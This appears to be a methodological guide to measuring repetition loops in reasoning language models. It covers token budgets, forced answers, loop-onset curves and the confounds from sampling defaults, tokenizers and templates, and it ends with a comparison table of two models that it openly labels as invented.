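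The accuracy columns follow a different pattern, with gains that peak at intermediate budgets and disappear at 81,920 tokens, where nearly all of the 9B model's responses finish with or without the edit. The edit evidently helped the models finish in time rather than making them better at mathematics. Across 450 comparisons at budgets up to 16,384 tokens, accuracy changed by about 0.9 points for every one-point change in the share of finished responses, with a correlation of 0.96. This pattern is clear, although the comparisons are far from independent because they reuse three models and three sets of problems.

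A high hit-limit rate does not necessarily mean looping. In the same data, the unedited 2B model hit the 34,000-token limit on 64 of the 200 problems. The study's detector, which looks for a 64-token stretch that occurs at least four times, flagged only 13 responses, so at least 51 of the 64 had no detected loop. Raising the limit to 81,920 tokens cut the unfinished share from 32% to 14% and raised accuracy from 66.5% to 80.5%, so many of the unfinished responses must have been making progress. All runs used a presence penalty of 1.5, which may have kept exact loops rare.

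### Caps, requests and forced answers

People use "budget" for three different controls. A hard cap stops the response after a set number of tokens, and the model gets no warning. A requested budget is an instruction in the prompt to use no more than a certain number of tokens. A forced answer ends the reasoning at a set point, usually by inserting the closing tag, and leaves the model tokens for an answer.

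Models follow requested budgets poorly. Verma asked two Qwen3 models to limit their reasoning on GSM8K problems and counted the tokens they used.

| Tokens requested | Used by Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Used by Qwen3-30B-A3B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 92.0% | 397 | 97.3% |
| 512 | 667 | 90.0% | 479 | 94.0% |
| 1,024 | 735 | 89.3% | 565 | 96.7% |

When asked to use 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B exceeded the budget on 82.5% of problems. Verma concludes that each model tends towards a length that depends on the problem. Raising the request to 1,024 tokens still increased Qwen3-8B's use by 70%, though the larger budget was probably no constraint at all on problems this easy.

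Asking models to stay within a larger token budget works little better. Twist and colleagues asked seven models to use at most 8,000 reasoning tokens on programming tasks. The share of OLMo3-7B's responses that exceeded this limit fell from 36% to 22%. Most of the other models changed much less, and OpenReason-7B went over more often. A looping rate measured with such a prompt describes how the model responds to an instruction, and only the hard cap actually limits the response's length.

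Forcing an answer controls the length of the reasoning, except for any reasoning that continues after the inserted tag. Twist and colleagues tried limits from 0 to 28,000 tokens in steps of 4,000, while keeping the total budget at 32,000. The limit that produced CodeReason-7B's gain of almost 20 points, mentioned earlier, also cut its mean output from roughly 20,000 tokens to 13,000. For most models, accuracy rose steeply over the first few thousand tokens of reasoning and then levelled off, although the stronger models often kept improving on hard programming problems. OpenReason-7B was most accurate with no reasoning.

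Forcing an answer also changes what accuracy measures, because a response stuck in a loop can now be marked correct. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) distinguishes two tests. One sets a fixed token budget and forces an answer only when the reasoning exceeds it, so responses that finish earlier keep their own answers. The other cuts every response at the same percentage of its length. Under a fixed budget, the accuracy of different methods for answering from unfinished reasoning converges as the budget grows, mainly because fewer responses need cutting. Testers should therefore report accuracy on the cut responses separately from overall accuracy.

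### One long run, cut at smaller budgets

With a hard cap, a tester doesn't need a new run for every budget. The model has no information about the cap, so the first 8,000 tokens of a response with a 32,000-token budget are as good a sample as a response with an 8,000-token budget. One long run can stand in for all the shorter ones:

1. Choose a budget large enough that most responses finish and nearly all the rest contain a loop. A small budget may fall far short of this. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found that Qwen3-32B still ran out of room on 59.7% of GPQA questions at 4,096 tokens.
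2. Store the tokens themselves as well as the text, because converting text back into tokens can shift positions slightly.
3. For each smaller budget, keep responses that fit within it and cut the others at the limit.
4. Run the loop detector and the scoring program again on the cut text, and recompute every measure.
5. Plot each measure against the budget, with error bars from resampling whole problems.

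Step 4 matters because some detectors only examine the end of the text. If a model loops from token 10,000 to token 20,000 and then recovers, such a detector would flag the response at a budget of 15,000 tokens but not at 32,000. Reusing the result from the full run would give the wrong looping rate at the smaller budget.

This method compares budgets more precisely than separate runs do because it uses the same responses for every budget. It removes the sampling noise between runs, but uncertainty from the choice of problems remains.

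### Plotting when loops begin

The long run also shows when loops begin. A response can start looping, finish with a right or wrong answer, or reach the limit before doing any of these. Jiang and colleagues treat right and wrong finishes as competing outcomes, where whichever comes first rules out the other. This approach extends naturally to loop onset as a third outcome. A response that loops and later recovers would then count as looping, because the loop came first.

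When every response has the same budget, the looping curve at token $t$ is simply the share of all responses whose loop began by then. The survival curve is the share that have neither looped nor finished. Budgets sometimes differ, for example when prompts of different lengths share a fixed context window. The looping curve is then

$$F_{\text{loop}}(t) = \sum_{u \le t} S(u^-)\,\frac{d_u}{n_u}$$

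where $d_u$ is the number of loops that begin at token $u$, $n_u$ is the number of responses still under observation just before it, with no loop and no finish, and $S(u^-)$ is the survival curve at that point.

A finished response can no longer loop, so treating it as if the budget had cut it off is a mistake, though a common one. Suppose that 60 of 100 responses finish within 10,000 tokens and 20 of the other 40 later begin to loop. The looping rate is 20%. A standard survival analysis that treats the 60 as cut off gives 50%, because it assumes they would have looped as often as the other 40 if they had kept going.

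The right-hand end of the curve can miss loops, because a detector cannot confirm a loop that begins just before the limit. Under the 30-gram rule, a loop with a 300-token period takes 5,730 tokens to confirm, so with a budget of 60,000 tokens the curve is complete for such loops only up to about token 54,000. For loops with a 1,000-token period, that point is about token 41,000.

Plotting a second curve, for the token at which the detector first flags each loop, shows how many loops a smaller budget would miss. In the example with four responses, two loops have begun by token 30,000 but the detector has flagged only one, so the onset curve is at 50% and the detection curve is at 25%. A 30,000-token budget would therefore miss one of the two loops.

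### When cutting stored outputs is invalid

When the token budget influences what the model writes, each budget needs a separate run, because cutting stored outputs does not reproduce the effect of a smaller budget. If the prompt states a budget, the model may plan differently from the first token, so cutting a response written under a request for 32,000 tokens does not show what the model would have written under a request for 8,000. Separate runs are also needed for each reasoning-effort setting, and for each budget when software tells the model how many tokens remain.

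Forcing an answer at a smaller budget requires running the model again from the cut, because the stored text does not contain the answer the model would have given there. *LLM Complexity* (2026) generates one reasoning text of up to 16,000 tokens per problem, cuts it at smaller budgets and prompts the model to answer from each partial text. This isolates how much the extra reasoning helps. But the method also prompts the model to continue where needed, so the texts may run past the point where the model would have stopped, which would make them unsuitable for measuring natural length or looping.

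A stored run is also unsuitable if the software stopped responses as soon as it detected a loop. Cutting stored responses short can only reproduce smaller token budgets. A 16,000-token run gives no direct evidence of what happens at 32,000 tokens, where slow solutions may finish and new loops may begin.

If the tester is unsure whether the limit affects the text, they can rerun some of the problems at one smaller budget and compare the results with those from the longer outputs cut to that length. Individual responses may differ, even under greedy decoding, because of the rounding effects described earlier, but the looping rate, accuracy and length should agree within their margins of error. If they don't, the tester should use a separate run for each budget.

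## Comparing models that run under different defaults

Temperature, sampling truncation, penalties and the token budget all change a model's looping rate, and model makers recommend different values for them. A gap in looping rate between two models may therefore come partly from their settings. For example, Pipis and colleagues compared models that each kept their own default top-p and top-k.

### Which comparisons hold up

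Those defaults make no difference at temperature 0, because greedy decoding takes the most probable token, which top-p and top-k never remove. They also can't account for the fall in each model's looping rate as temperature rises, because that model's top-p and top-k stayed the same throughout.

Comparisons between models are less reliable at higher temperatures. The OpenThinker3 students wrote longer responses than their teacher, QwQ-32B, but a stricter top-p or top-k makes sampling less random, so different defaults could have widened or narrowed the gap. The students probably write more, but to measure how much more, we would need to rerun all three models with the same top-p and top-k.

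The comparison between small and large models under greedy decoding is robust. With the same budget and detector, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B looped in 76% of responses and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in 37%. The margin of error on this 39-point gap is about 16 points, even if all repeats of a problem give the same result. The smaller model also looped more at all eight detection thresholds, by 25 to 50 points.

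That result may not extend to other families or other kinds of loop. Duan and colleagues used the same sampling settings for all their open-weight models and found no significant link between size and looping. Larger models may loop less often in text but not in long calculations. On LoopBench at a temperature of 0.6, the share of responses with repeated statements fell from 10.43% for Qwen3-8B to 4.29% for Qwen3-32B, but the share with repeated digits rose from 18.86% to 26.43%.

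OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses and its teacher, QwQ-32B, in 4%, a gap that is also too large to be chance. But the student is about one-twentieth of the teacher's size, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from size and how much from learning from another model's outputs. Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is as large as QwQ-32B and looped in 37% of responses. The 7B student looped in 10% of responses, 6 points more than the teacher, but the margin of error is about 9 points, so the AIME results alone can't show whether their looping rates differ.

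The comparison before and after reinforcement learning is the weakest. Phi-4-reasoning looped in 43% of responses, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which had some extra reinforcement learning, looped in 45%. Treating the two results as separate samples gives a margin of error of about 18 points on the difference, so the extra training could have lowered looping by as much as 16 points or raised it by as much as 20. A paired analysis of the stored responses would narrow this range, and testing on more problems would narrow it further. Even then, the result would cover only one light round of training in one model family.

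### Reasoning models against instruction-tuned models

Pipis and colleagues found that reasoning models loop more than their ordinary instruction-following counterparts, but the two groups had different budgets and detectors. The values in the table come from applying the detection formula given earlier to a loop that begins at the first token.

| Model | Budget (tokens) | Copies required | Longest period that can count (tokens) |
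|---|---|---|---|
| All reasoning models | 30,000 | 20 | 1,577 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 30,000 | 10 | 3,330 |
| Phi-4 | 14,000 | 10 | 1,552 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 3,000 | 10 | 330 |

The conclusion still holds for the two models with 30,000 tokens, because the looser rule can only raise their looping rates and their reasoning counterparts still looped more. Duan and colleagues also found more looping in a reasoning model when they used identical settings for both models. On LoopBench, R1-Distill-Llama-8B repeated statements in 24.57% of responses, compared with 2.86% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

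The Phi-4 comparison probably holds too. Phi-4 had less than half the token budget of Phi-4-reasoning, but its loops needed only half as many copies to count, so the two differences almost cancel for loops that begin early, though not for late ones. If a loop begins at token 10,000, the longest period that can count is 441 tokens for Phi-4 and 1,051 for Phi-4-reasoning.

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct needs to be rerun. Its 3,000-token budget is too small to count loops with a period above 330 tokens (9 × 331 + 30 = 3,009), even if they start at the first token. This model barely looped, while Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had ten times the budget, did loop. Some of that difference may be due to the budget.

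This model allowed at most about 3,000 tokens, so the tester has to cut the reasoning model's stored responses to that length. With 10 copies required to count as a loop, the comparison would show which model loops more within 3,000 tokens. It would miss loops that begin later, which may be most of a reasoning model's loops.

### What model makers recommend

A tester who follows each maker's recommended settings will run the models under very different conditions. The table below draws on model cards and guides from 2025 and 2026. The DeepSeek V4 settings come from vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* and from *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, a copy of the model card from the hosting company FriendliAI. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.5 Highlights* reproduces Qwen's advice, and Unsloth's *Gemma 4* gives Google's defaults. The LFM2.5 settings come from Liquid AI and vLLM.

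| Model | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.6 | 0.95 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 | 1.0 | 1.0, or 0.95 for agents | – | – |
| Qwen3.5, general reasoning | 1.0 | 0.95 | 20 | presence 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5, precise coding | 0.6 | 0.95 | 20 | none |
| Gemma 4 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 64 | – |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 0.1 | – | 50 | repetition 1.1 |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 0.2 | – | 80 | repetition 1.05 |
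| LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking | 0.05 | – | 50 | repetition 1.05 |

The temperatures differ by a factor of 20. Some makers also recommend a penalty, which may be meant specifically to suppress loops. For example, FriendliAI's *Qwen3 Highlights* includes advice to set the presence penalty to 1.5 if a Qwen3 model produces "endless repetitions".

"Recommended settings" can also refer to several configurations of the same model. For most of the image benchmarks on its Qwen3.5-2B model card, Qwen used a temperature of 0.6 and a presence penalty of 1.5, which matches neither Qwen3.5 row in the table. If the software subtracts the penalty before applying the temperature $t$, the penalty divides the odds of a token that has already appeared, relative to one that hasn't, by $e^{1.5/t}$. This factor is 4.5 at a temperature of 1.0 and 12.2 at 0.6, so the same penalty is much stronger at the lower temperature.

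Published recommendations sometimes conflict. A user noticed that the model card for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave two sets of values for the same mode, with presence penalties of 1.5 and 2.0, and later found that they matched. krampenschiesser, in *Small readme change needed for run parameters*, reported that Liquid AI's documentation gave a temperature of 0.1 for LFM2.5-8B-A1B while the model card gave 0.2. The company preferred the card's settings but thought either should work. A tester should therefore record the values used and the date of the card, since the defaults may have changed a month later.

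Even a correct temperature value may have no effect. In *fix*, VINAY-UMRETHE found that the settings file for LFM2.5-2.6B set the temperature to 0.1 without turning sampling on. This triggered a warning in the Transformers library that the temperature applies only when sampling is on. A tester who relied on that file could have run greedy decoding while reporting a temperature of 0.1.

Newer models add settings for how much to reason. DeepSeek lets users of V4.1 Flash choose any reasoning effort from 1 to 100. According to vLLM's guide, DeepSeek V4 Pro needs room for about 393,000 tokens at its highest setting to avoid truncation. A 30,000-token budget could cut off much of its normal reasoning at that setting, so evaluators have to choose the budget and effort together.

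### When the interface hides the reasoning

Some commercial interfaces do not let users set a reasoning model's temperature. Some also return only a summary of the chain of thought, or none of it, so a text detector can't find loops in the hidden part. The tester can still record the number of tokens billed, the stop reason and whether an answer arrived. These are enough to calculate a hit-limit rate but not a looping rate.

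Duan and colleagues found less looping in closed models, but they ran those models with default settings and the open-weight models with a repetition penalty of 1.1. In thinking mode, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 each repeated statements in 0.29% of LoopBench responses, or two out of 700. These two models may rarely loop, but a detector that received only summaries of their reasoning would also find few such loops, even if the full reasoning contained many.

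Choosing tasks with short answers does not remove the problem. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 open and closed models on logic problems whose solutions are only a few pages long. They argue that failures therefore can't result from truncation or too small an output budget. This is reasonable for the proof itself, but a reasoning model may use up its whole budget before it starts writing it.

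### One model, two very different looping rates

Phi-4-reasoning has a looping rate of 43% on AIME problems in one study and 3.33% in another. Nearly everything about the two measurements differs:

| | Pipis and colleagues | Duan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Looping rate | 43% | 3.33% |
| Problems | 60, from 2024 and 2025 | 30, from 2025 |
| Responses per problem | 20 | apparently 1 |
| Temperature | 0 | 0.6 |
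| Top-p and top-k | the model's defaults, which have no effect at 0 | 0.9 and 15 |
| Repetition penalty | none | 1.1 |
| What counts as a loop | a 30-gram at least 20 times | more than 500 tokens of repeating digits, or repeated sentences |
| Token budget | 30,000 | not given with the decoding settings |

Prompts, software and number formats may differ as well.

If there was one response per problem, the 3.33% represents a single looping response, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 17%. The 43% has a margin of error of at most about 13 points. The two rates are too far apart for chance to explain the difference.

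Temperature probably doesn't fully explain the difference between the two studies. Duan and colleagues also ran the model at a temperature of 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding, and found a looping rate of 10%. The interval for that rate is about 2% to 27%, which is still below the other study's range.

The repetition penalty is a likely second cause, because it lowers the scores of the tokens in the short line that this model often repeats. The detectors are a less likely cause, because a rule that looks for repeated sentences should catch this kind of loop. A smaller budget could also have left less room for loops.

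The effect of temperature depends on the kind of loop. When Duan and colleagues raised the temperature on LoopBench from 0.1 to 0.6 and then 1.0, the share of Phi-4-reasoning's responses with repeated statements fell from 33.43% to 13.43% and then 9.00%. But the share with repeated digits rose from 19.71% to 27.81% and then 38.86%. The combined rate fell and then rose. Top-p and top-k changed along with temperature, so temperature may not be responsible for all of these changes.

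A tester could find the cause of the AIME gap in three steps:

1. Take the stored greedy responses to the 2025 problems and apply both detectors. This removes the difference in problems and shows the effect of the detector, without any new runs.
2. Keep the budget fixed and run the model at temperatures of 0 and 0.6, each with and without the penalty. The four results show what each setting does alone and whether the two together do more.
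3. Change top-p and top-k to 0.9 and 15, then try other budgets.

The two studies show that Phi-4-reasoning loops often under greedy decoding without a penalty and seldom on AIME problems under the other study's settings, but not how much of the difference in looping comes from temperature.

### Differences that a list of settings can miss

Two models with the same sampling settings may still use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. If one model averages 4 characters per token and another 3.2, a repeated 400-character passage is 100 tokens long for the first and 125 for the second. The 30-gram rule then flags the loop after 1,930 tokens for the first model and 2,405 for the second. A 30,000-token budget also holds about 120,000 characters for the first model but 96,000 for the second.

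The tokenizer's effect can be larger for digits. A rule that requires more than 500 tokens of repeating digits needs about 500 digits if each digit is a separate token, but about 1,500 if the tokenizer puts three digits in each token. Counting n-grams in words and digit loops in characters makes the detector fairer. The tester should also report reasoning length in characters.

The number format matters too, since heavy quantisation can sharply increase looping. In *Very bad results with model quant and KV cache quant*, a Gemma 4 user reports good results only with BF16. One report is weak evidence about Gemma, but when a tester compares a quantised version of one model with a full-precision version of another, any difference may come from the number format rather than the models.

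A chat template, which converts a conversation into the model's input text, can turn reasoning on or off. Qwen says its Qwen3.5 models reason by default, but a page for a repackaged Qwen3.5-9B, *Enabling or disabling reasoning (default is disabled)*, describes reasoning as off by default for the small models. Two testers could therefore both run "Qwen3.5-9B with default settings", one with reasoning on and the other with it off.

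Templates can also cause errors when a program separates reasoning from answers. The template for LFM2.5-2.6B inserts the tag that opens the reasoning, so the model's own output contains only the closing tag. A program that searches the output for both tags would find no reasoning to check for loops.

Example code is another source of accidental settings. Liquid AI's quick-start code for LFM2.5-2.6B limits output to 512 tokens, although the model always reasons before it answers. With that limit, the 30-gram rule can't count any loop with a period above 25 tokens. vLLM's guide to the LFM2.5 models advises against setting a limit, because a limit would cut off the chain of thought.

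The reasoning mode and the way software separates reasoning from the answer can greatly affect a model's benchmark score. People trying to reproduce Liquid AI's benchmark results ran Qwen3.5-4B on IFStruct, one of the benchmarks in the company's comparison, with the same weights and seeds each time. Changing only those two settings gave scores of 86.00%, 61.50% and 16.00%. On Liquid AI's page for LFM2.5-2.6B, they requested the exact model and software versions, templates, reasoning modes, sampling settings, seeds and server commands.

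The company's published scores are 36.25% for Qwen3.5-4B and 85.49% for LFM2.5-2.6B. Depending on the setup, Qwen3.5-4B could score slightly above LFM2.5-2.6B or almost 70 points below it. The same setup choices determine whether a model writes a chain of thought and whether a loop detector receives it, although these scores are not looping rates.

The writers also scored 49.43% on BFCLv4, a test of software tool use, where the company reports 56.88%. They noticed that the public code sets the temperature to 0.001, but their version of vLLM raises it to 0.01. This matters mainly when two tokens are almost equally likely. If their probabilities are 50.1% and 49.9% at temperature 1, sampling picks the more likely token 98% of the time at 0.001 but only 60% of the time at 0.01. The change could alter some responses, but nothing in the request shows that it caused the 7-point gap.

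### Two protocols

The first protocol uses the same settings for every model. The tester turns off all penalties and fixes the temperature, top-p, top-k, number format and serving software. Reasoning is on for every model, and the budget is large enough for the one that reasons longest. This tests whether the models themselves differ in how often they loop under those conditions.

Running every model at the same settings is not neutral, however. A temperature of 0.6, for example, is above the 0.1 recommended for LFM2.5-2.6B and below the 1.0 recommended for DeepSeek V4. The tester should therefore use several temperatures. If one model loops less at all of them, that is much stronger evidence than a result at one temperature. If the order changes with temperature, no single ranking is correct.

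The second protocol runs each model with its maker's recommended settings, including any penalty and reasoning effort. This shows what users will get with those settings, and it may be the only option for closed models. But it can't show that one model is less prone to looping than another, because a penalty may be suppressing the loops.

Running both protocols takes twice as much compute but lets the tester separate two questions that readers often confuse. If the results disagree, the tester can also run each model with the other's recommended settings. If the looping rate changes with the settings in both models, the settings are probably the cause.

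The table below reports an invented comparison between two invented models, Alder-8B and Birch-7B. Unfinished responses count as incorrect. When both models use the same settings, Alder's looping rate is 7 points higher than Birch's, with a margin of error of 3.2 points from a problem-by-problem comparison. When each uses its recommended settings, Alder's rate is 1 point lower, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. The results support the claim that Alder is more prone to looping at a temperature of 0.6, but not that it loops more or less than Birch for users who follow the makers' recommendations.

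With Alder's recommended settings, the hand check found twice as many loops as the detector did, possibly because the penalty disrupted exact repetition. Alder answers more problems correctly with those settings but writes longer responses, so the better choice of settings depends on whether accuracy or shorter responses matter more.

| Invented example | Alder, common | Birch, common | Alder, recommended | Birch, recommended |
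|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of model card | – | – | 2 November 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| Number format | BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | BF16 |
| Serving software | vLLM, same version | vLLM, same version | vLLM, same version | vLLM, same version |
| Reasoning mode | on | on | on | on |
| Problems × responses | 300 × 4 | 300 × 4 | 300 × 4 | 300 × 4 |
| Temperature | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Top-p | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
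| Top-k | off | off | 20 | 50 |
| Penalty | none | none | presence 1.5 | repetition 1.1 |
| Token budget | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| Characters per token | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Looping rate (30 words, 20 times) | 12% ± 3.0 | 5% ± 2.0 | 2% ± 1.2 | 3% ± 1.5 |
| Looping rate (30 words, 60 times) | 9% | 4% | 1% | 2% |
| Looping rate corrected by hand check | 13% | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| Correct | 62% | 58% | 66% | 59% |
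| Wrong | 24% | 35% | 30% | 37% |
| Unfinished (hit the limit) | 14% | 7% | 4% | 4% |
| Median length, finished responses (tokens) | 8,200 | 6,300 | 9,700 | 6,100 |
| Mean length, all responses (tokens) | 12,220 | 8,750 | 11,360 | 7,808 |
| Mean length, all responses (characters) | 48,880 | 31,500 | 45,440 | 28,109 |
| Tokens per correct answer | 19,710 | 15,086 | 17,212 | 13,234 |
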